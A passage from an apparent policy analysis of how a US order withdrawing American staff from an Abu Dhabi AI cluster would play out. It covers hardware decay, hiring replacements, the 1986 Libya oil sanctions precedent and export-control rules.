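The calculation's weakness is that it treats people as interchangeable. The 16 remaining network engineers might not include anyone with the main administrator password, or they might include the person who designed the network. An official could ask the operators which tasks only one or two people know how to do, and a list of those people might predict the outcome better than the headcount.

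### How an unrepaired cluster decays

A cluster that keeps its staff but gets no new parts loses capacity slowly. Assuming 5 percent of its chips fail permanently each year, a 100,000-chip cluster would lose about 96 chips a week.

Published failure rates mostly count interruptions, not dead chips, so they don't replace the 5 percent, but they help put an upper limit on it. If each of the 17 failures in *From Detection to Recovery* had destroyed one chip, the annual loss would be about 22 percent, or 430 chips a week in a cluster of 100,000. Meta's report on Llama 3 attributed 148 interruptions to faulty chips and 72 to faults in the chips' memory. If all of those faults had been permanent, the loss would be about 9 percent a year, or 175 chips a week. The real rate is probably lower, since some of the faulty chips would have worked again after a reset.

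Without a repair crew, a cluster can lose the use of more chips than actually fail. Nvidia's GB300 systems hold four chips in each removable tray, and if one chip fails, the operator may have to take the whole tray out of service. The table assumes the 5 percent rate, with failures spread at random across 100,000 chips.

| Time without repairs | Chips that have failed | Chips in trays with at least one failure |
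|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 1,300 | 5,000 |
| 6 months | about 2,500 | 9,750 |
| 1 year | 5,000 | about 18,500 |
| 2 years | 9,750 | about 33,700 |

A repair crew without new parts could probably combine working components from broken trays and hold losses closer to those in the middle column. That gives the host a reason to keep its technicians even if it cannot buy spares.

Spare capacity delays the effect. If nobody repaired anything, a cluster with 5 percent extra machines would use up its spares in about three months, and one with 20 percent extra would use them up in a little over a year. The spares would run out sooner than this because they also have to cover machines that are only temporarily out of service. Companies normally replace their chips and servers every three to six years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so a host cut off from repairs would still have most of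 its cluster when newer chips elsewhere had made it less valuable.

### Using a finished model

Running a finished model takes fewer people than training a new one. Even a very large model can fit on one or a few racks, and each copy answers requests independently. If a chip fails, one copy stops and the others continue, whereas the same failure during training can interrupt the whole job. A cluster of 100,000 chips has nearly 1,400 racks of 72 chips, so it could lose many racks and still serve a country the size of the Emirates.

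In the invented example, the departures that ended the training run would not stop a service that runs a finished model. Suppose the service needs ten people for the network and cluster software and eight to look after the model. After the Americans leave, 16 people remain in the first role and ten in the second, which is enough for both.

Twitter is a loose comparison. Elon Musk cut its staff from almost 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months of buying it in October 2022, and the service stayed up, although it had more outages. But he could choose who stayed, and he kept all the passwords. A host that lost its American staff might have neither advantage.

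The host would also need a copy of a model. OpenAI could delete its weights from the site before its staff left, or from California afterward if it still had access. Aschenbrenner notes that physical access to the machines makes weights much easier to steal, so if OpenAI left them behind, the host would have a better chance of stealing them than a distant hacker would.

The host could otherwise download an open model, whose weights the developer has published. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that open-source models are among the things giving the Gulf states more autonomy. The replacement might be worse than OpenAI's best model, but ministries and hospitals could keep using AI. The Emirati government would have a strong reason to arrange this quickly because 59.4 percent of the population uses generative AI, the highest share of any country, according to Microsoft.

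Running finished models may also become a larger share of the work at offshore clusters. Brookings cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that it will use more energy than training from 2027, but adds that a 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI found the trend unclear. If McKinsey is right, a growing share of the work at these clusters will be the kind that a stop-work order is least able to interrupt.

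## Replacing Americans with local or third-country staff

In the invented example, the Americans' departure leaves the network team four people short and the training team 15 short. If the owner finds two qualified network engineers a week, the network team is fully staffed again in two weeks. If it finds one qualified person a week for the training team, that team takes 15 weeks. A stop-work order against a host-owned cluster therefore delays the owner, and the length of the delay depends mostly on how fast the owner can hire.

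### The refilling time

The calculation divides the number of missing staff by the number of people hired per week who can do the job on arrival. The results vary considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Network team | Training team |
|---|---|---|
| Two network hires and one training hire a week | 2 weeks | 15 weeks |
| The same, but the first hires start four weeks later | 6 weeks | 19 weeks |
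| The same, but each team also loses one person every two weeks | about 3 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Hiring at half the speed | 4 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Everyone works 50 hours a week instead of 40 | no gap | 10 weeks |

Resignations hurt the training team most because it hires slowly. If one person joined and one left each week, the team would never recover. The first senior replacement would quite likely take four weeks or more to arrive, since senior people often owe their current employer several months' notice.

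Money is unlikely to limit the hiring. The harder limit is the number of people able and willing to do the work in Abu Dhabi. Reuters puts the cost of the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster at $30 billion, so the first 200 MW would cost roughly $6 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $23 million for each idle week. The true loss would be smaller, because buildings last longer than chips and the owner could run finished models while it recruited. Even so, a $1 million bonus for each of the 15 missing people would cost $15 million, less than one idle week.

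### American oil workers in Libya, 1986

The US government has ordered Americans out of a foreign industry before. In December 1981 President Ronald Reagan called on the roughly 1,500 Americans still in Libya to leave or face legal action, according to the reference series Country Studies. After Palestinian gunmen attacked the Rome and Vienna airports in December 1985, he went much further. Using IEEPA, he barred Americans from living in Libya, traveling there or doing business with Libyans, unless they were married to one, and gave them until February 1, 1986. (IEEPA's travel exemption came later, so a president could not repeat that part today.)

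The State Department estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 Americans were working in Libya and that at least half had left before the deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Administration Quietly Puts Libya Sanctions Into Effect* (1986). The article quoted a department official who said that anyone staying for a well-paid job was "better off not coming home", where they faced up to ten years in jail and a $50,000 fine.

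About two weeks after the deadline, an estimated half of the 1,500 American workers and family members in Libya had never left or had come back, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Libya, life seems to go on as usual*. Some flew to Malta and returned. Libya's national oil company made it easier to return by offering departing Americans two months' extra pay and holding their jobs open for that time, NZPA-AP's *Sanctions pain doubted* reported.

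If half the Americans in the invented example defied the order, neither team would fail. The training team would keep 30 people and needs 25, and the network team would keep 28 and needs 20. The training team would fail only if more than 25 of its 40 Americans left, and the network team only if more than 20 of its 24 did. Compliance would probably be higher in Abu Dhabi, where many of the Americans work for American companies that would suspend them, but the Libya case shows that some people covered by an order may not obey it.

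By early February, less than four weeks after the order, European technicians were arriving in Libya at premium salaries, an oil executive told NZPA-AP. The CIA's *The Libyan Oil Industry* (1986) had estimated that 500 to 800 Americans worked in the oil fields and that Libya could replace them from its own staff, Western Europe, Canada and the Soviet bloc. After an earlier American withdrawal in 1982, four Canadians had applied for every available job. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Firms Seen Obeying U.S. Rules on Libya* (1986), most American service companies worked in Libya through European subsidiaries, often with European staff, and the order exempted foreign subsidiaries.

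The five American oil companies ceased operations by June 30, a later deadline than their employees had, MEES's *US Oil Companies Cease Operations; Legal Status in Suspended Animation* reported. Libya's national oil company then ran the fields, renamed the largest American-led venture Waha, and sold the American companies' share of the oil, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Impasse in Libya*.

Early reports disagreed about output. European oil specialists told NZPA-AP that shipments were virtually unaffected at a million barrels a day, while Western experts told The Christian Science Monitor that exports had fallen by about 23 percent. The annual figures in the CIA's *International Energy Statistical Review* (1987) are more consistent with the first account. Libya's production rose 6 percent, from 1,069,000 barrels a day in 1985 to 1,137,000 in 1986. Excluding Saudi Arabia, which raised its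 output sharply that year, the other OPEC members also produced about 6 percent more.

The later figures are worse for Libya. In the first quarter of 1987, after the American companies had stopped work, output was 19 percent below the 1986 average. But OPEC had just agreed to cut production, and Nigeria's output fell by 18 percent and Kuwait's by 28 percent in the same period. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed the evidence that spring and judged the effect on Libya's oil industry minimal in *International Trade* (1987).

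Replacing American staff would be harder for an owner in Abu Dhabi than it was for Libya. Libya was pumping about 1.1 million barrels of oil a day with the capacity for 1.6 million, so it could lose a good deal of skill before output suffered, whereas the owner of an AI cluster wants to use every machine. Libya was also hiring during an oil slump, when, by the CIA's account, the market was full of talent "hungry for work", but people who can run a large training job are in short supply in 2026. Most oilfield equipment was available from several countries, unlike Nvidia's racks. Libya's experience is therefore decent evidence that a host can replace technicians within weeks, but weak evidence about replacing the training team.

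Libya also had fewer Americans to replace by 1986. The CIA (1981) counted about 2,500 US personnel in the country and forecast that if Libya interned or expelled the oil companies' American staff, production capacity would fall within a few months to between 700,000 and 1.2 million barrels a day. Exxon left in 1981 and Mobil in 1982, but the CIA still put capacity at 1.6 million barrels a day in January 1986. The forecast was never properly tested, because the Americans left gradually and Libya replaced them as they went.

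The sanctions' role in the slower damage to Libya's oil industry is harder to judge. A Houston consulting engineer, quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Libya's Problems and Prospects*, blamed them for poor maintenance and deteriorating hardware at refineries and oil fields. But before the 1986 order, the CIA had already described years of neglected maintenance and partly blamed Libyan management. In January 1989 Washington eased the ban, allowing the five companies to move their operations to foreign subsidiaries or run them with third-country nationals, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Modifies Libya Sanctions to Protect 5 Firms’ Oil Interests*.

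### The Gulf during the Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 is a second test. *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, an article in The Bulwark by two Carnegie Endowment fellows, reports that foreign workers left the Gulf. Amazon's data centers there were offline for months, but this doesn't show that data centers fail when foreign workers leave, because the effect of their departure is mixed with other effects of the war.

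Amazon gave a different reason, saying in a notice quoted by Fortune (2026) that the strikes had caused structural damage and interrupted power, and that firefighting had caused water damage. At the end of April, it still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Some customers' work continued to run normally, according to a notice quoted by Tom's Hardware. Services were still disrupted in September.

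Amazon could send engineers and parts from anywhere in the world, and no US order stopped it. The length of the outage therefore reflects how long it takes to rebuild a bombed data center, and is almost no evidence of how losing staff would affect one. However, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon warned early on that recovery required careful assessment to keep its operators safe, so danger to workers probably delayed some repairs.

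The departures matter more for the hiring rate. The Carnegie fellows didn't say how many people left or how many of them worked in data centers. But the people most likely to leave a war zone are expatriates with somewhere else to go, and an owner in Abu Dhabi would look for replacements among the same people. If an order came during a new round of strikes, the owner could be hiring slowly and losing staff at the same time, neither of which would happen in a quiet year. In the table above, either hiring at half speed or losing one person every two weeks lengthens the training team's recovery from 15 weeks to 30. With both at once, departures would cancel out the hires and the team would never recover.

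### Who could be hired

The Gulf's own laboratories are the quickest source of staff who can train AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center funded by the Abu Dhabi government, trained its Falcon 180B model in 2023 on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. In May 2025 it released the Falcon-H1 family, with models of up to 34 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). It released a small reasoning model, Falcon-H1R, in January 2026.

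In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open model Qwen. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed its test scores, partly because some test problems had also been in its training data. In December 2025 the university released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch, and it released a reasoning version the next month.

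Saudi Arabia's main model is ALLaM. The government's data authority built most of the early versions on top of Meta's Llama 2. Humain, a state-owned AI company, took over the work and launched a chat service on a 34-billion-parameter version in August 2025. Humain said that about 120 specialists in the kingdom had developed the model.

These results show that Gulf institutions can train a useful model, which was in doubt a few years ago. They are weaker evidence that those institutions can run a cluster of 100,000 chips. Falcon 180B used about 4 percent as many, which the institute rented from Amazon, whose staff maintained the machines. G42 and MBZUAI trained the first version of Jais, their Arabic model, on a supercomputer in California built by the American company Cerebras. No Gulf laboratory is known to have run a job near the size of the Abu Dhabi cluster.

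Many of the people building the models are also foreigners. Engineers from the French company LightOn helped create the early Falcon models, and several then left to start their own company in Paris. MBZUAI's model institute has offices in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley. Everyone in the Silicon Valley office is a US person, so a broad order would bar them from helping, along with any Americans on the staff in Abu Dhabi.

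Still, the Emirati government could ask its own institutions for 15 people and perhaps have them within a week or two. They would probably be enough to train a model on a few thousand chips. It is much less certain that they could keep a run going across the whole cluster, with a failure every half hour.

The network and repair teams could draw on a larger pool. American cloud companies have run data centers in the Emirates since 2019, so some engineers there, most of them expatriates, know how such sites work. India, a short flight away, has many more people who manage servers for foreign companies. Few of them will have worked on the fast networks that link AI chips during training, so some would need weeks of supervised work before they counted as qualified. Making two network hires a week looks easy, and an owner that poached the American operators' foreign staff could fill all four places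 in days.

Experienced training engineers are concentrated in the United States, China and a few European cities. Mistral, a French AI company, trains its own models on thousands of Nvidia chips and has been a partner of G42 since 2025. London also has large laboratories, but most have American owners, who would be unlikely to lend staff. Hiring one engineer a week from Europe seems possible with enough money, but the first might take a month or two to arrive.

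Outside the United States, China has the most people with the right experience. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a training job on more than 12,000 chips. But according to Reuters, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. Hiring Chinese engineers would give Washington a reason to stop the shipments. Under the item-based rules, showing these engineers controlled American technology would also generally count as sending it to China. A host that had already seized the cluster and lost its chip supply would have much less reason to avoid hiring them.

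### What new staff would still lack

Local or third-country staff could take over the machines, but they would still need help from US vendors. When an operator's staff cannot solve a problem in a large cluster, they send the logs to Nvidia or Cisco, whose engineers may recognize the fault from another customer's site and supply corrected firmware. Both companies are US persons, so a broad order would end this help even if the engineer handling the case were in Bangalore. A foreign subsidiary could provide this support on its own only if it did not need its parent's software or staff.

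The cluster would keep working after support ended, and the owner could keep updating much of the software used to train and run models because it is open-source. But only the manufacturer can write and sign firmware, so without its updates, known faults would remain and newly discovered security holes would stay open. A G42 engineer could tolerate that for months, but it would become a serious handicap over a year or two, especially if a new kind of model needed features that the old firmware lacked.

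Spare parts would run short more slowly than staff but would be harder to replace. There is no second source for Nvidia's GB300 trays, and the Taiwanese companies that assemble the racks deal in items subject to the EAR. The owner could buy some parts secretly, as Libya did. The oil executive told NZPA-AP that American-made spares had to come "in roundabout ways", and the CIA thought that Libya could get most of what it needed from European subsidiaries. But the CIA found that the most noticeable effect of the 1982 export controls was that Libya could not get the most advanced computer equipment, so it struggled to process large amounts of seismic data. Middlemen could get some of the embargoed goods, but more slowly and at a higher price.

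Some know-how is also legally controlled. The EAR does not restrict published manuals, but confidential service instructions for advanced chips count as controlled technology, and the owner may have only the instructions that American field engineers left on site. If the departing staff took the administrator passwords and their notes on the network setup, that could be the worst problem in the first week.

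### General Prohibition Ten

A US-person rule cannot stop British or Indian technicians who replace Americans, but General Prohibition Ten can, at least on paper. BIS's *Part 736* contains the EAR's ten general prohibitions, which set out what people may not do without permission. General Prohibition Seven, which covers the US-person rule, applies only "if you are a 'U.S. person'". General Prohibition Ten begins "You may not" and has no such condition.

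It forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use, transport "or otherwise service" an item when four things are true:

- the item is subject to the EAR, as Nvidia's servers are;
- someone has exported, reexported or transferred it, or is about to;
- a violation of the export rules has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with that item;
- the person knows about the violation.

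No license exception applies, so a technician in this position needs specific permission from BIS.

The third condition causes the most difficulty for an official. If the host's new use of the machines needs no license, there may be no violation, and the replacements can work freely. That could happen in the Emirates, given the approvals of July 2026. BIS might have a way around this if an American defied a stop-work order and kept repairing the servers. Her work would violate the EAR, and BIS might argue that the violation occurred "in connection with" those servers, so that nobody who knows of it may service them. The wording allows this reading, but BIS is not known to have used it, and a court might find it too convenient. It would also apply to the hospital that uses the servers and the American company that comes to shut them down safely.

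BIS could establish knowledge more easily, by publishing a notice that names the cluster and the violation or by writing to the companies that supply the cluster's staff. A Taiwanese server maker or a British staffing company would care about the prohibition because it depends on American parts, customers or banks, though an individual technician in Abu Dhabi might not. The prohibition would probably stop foreign companies from helping and leave the owner with the people it had hired directly.

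BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026), which concerned Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, also addressed data centers that already held chips supplied without a license. It said that "bona fide operators" who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing those chips "because of this guidance, until further notice". BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (June 2026) added that the guidance covered servers and other products containing the chips.

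All four activities are on General Prohibition Ten's list, so the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reads the sentence as a partial exception to the prohibition. It advises operators to recheck their obligations whenever they take on customers, add capacity or change their services. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS never defined a bona fide operator, and Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* calls the sentence a "limited temporary reprieve".

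A government that had seized a cluster would struggle to pass as a bona fide operator, but a British maintenance company it hired might try. The sentence shouldn't protect either of them from a new order, because it covers only the effects of the May guidance, and BIS could remove any doubt with a line in the order. The agency's past decisions are more worrying for an official. In May, and again with the 90-day grace period in November's section 744.24, BIS let existing data centers keep running while it decided who could have the chips. Hosts may conclude that it would hesitate to use General Prohibition Ten to shut one down.

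### Hiring ahead of an order

An owner that expects an order can make most of the replacements beforehand. In the invented example, each team can survive a complete withdrawal if no more than half its members are Americans, so the owner has to replace 4 Americans on the network team and 15 on the training team. It can do this without dismissing anyone. If a fifth of the Americans leave each year through normal turnover and the owner fills every vacancy with a non-American, the network team reaches that level in about ten months and the training team in a little over two years.

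Replacing Americans reduces the order's effect long before the two years are up. At one hire a week, the order would delay the training team by 15 weeks if issued today. After a year, 32 Americans would remain on the team and the delay would be 7 weeks. After two years, it would be a week or two.

The owner could replace its American staff faster by appointing a deputy for each American whose job nobody else can do. Hiring 19 deputies, one for each position it needs to cover, would cost $9.5 million a year at $500,000 each, less than half the earlier estimate for one idle week. The deputies would also learn the passwords, the network layout and the recurring faults of particular machines, which someone hired after the order could not.

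Libya seems to have adapted in this way between 1981 and 1986. The number of Americans there fell, and European and Asian companies, including subsidiaries of American ones, came to dominate its oil equipment market. The CIA listed these trends among its reasons for expecting the 1986 sanctions to have a limited effect. The oil slump and the departures of Exxon and Mobil also contributed, so the changes can't be attributed entirely to the earlier threats. Chinese chipmakers had similar reasons to adapt after 2022.

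Replacing Americans with local staff can leave a company with worse management. Libya pushed its oil industry to hire Libyans, and according to the CIA, this drove out skilled foreign middle managers and weakened decision-making. An Emirati owner that rejected the best American candidate for every opening would end up with a somewhat worse team, and its American partners would notice. But a preference for local deputies would not look unusual, because the Emirates already requires larger private companies to raise the share of Emiratis in skilled jobs.

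OpenAI and Oracle gain little from hiring fewer Americans in Abu Dhabi, because an order would bind the companies themselves. Khazna, G42 and any other owner that hopes to keep operating after the American companies leave do have a reason to replace Americans. Officials should therefore look at the owner's hiring, which is harder to see from Washington than Oracle's.

The threat to order Americans out of a cluster weakens every year, but that is a reason to use it early only if something at the cluster is worth stopping now. Otherwise, the order would give up the influence and information that Americans on site provide in return for a few months' delay. It would also lead other owners in the Gulf to hire deputies, including those that had never thought about it. Leaving the threat unused gives up less, provided that owners aren't already adapting. They have some reason to, since they saw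 American companies withdraw from Chinese plants in 2022 and Anthropic shut off its models within hours in 2026.

Even while unused, the order may give an owner that needs its American staff a reason to turn away customers Washington objects to. That reason disappears once the owner no longer needs those staff. BIS could ask operators each year how many US persons hold each critical role and for the names of their likely replacements. In the invented example, the warning would come when the number of Americans on the training team fell from 40 to 25.
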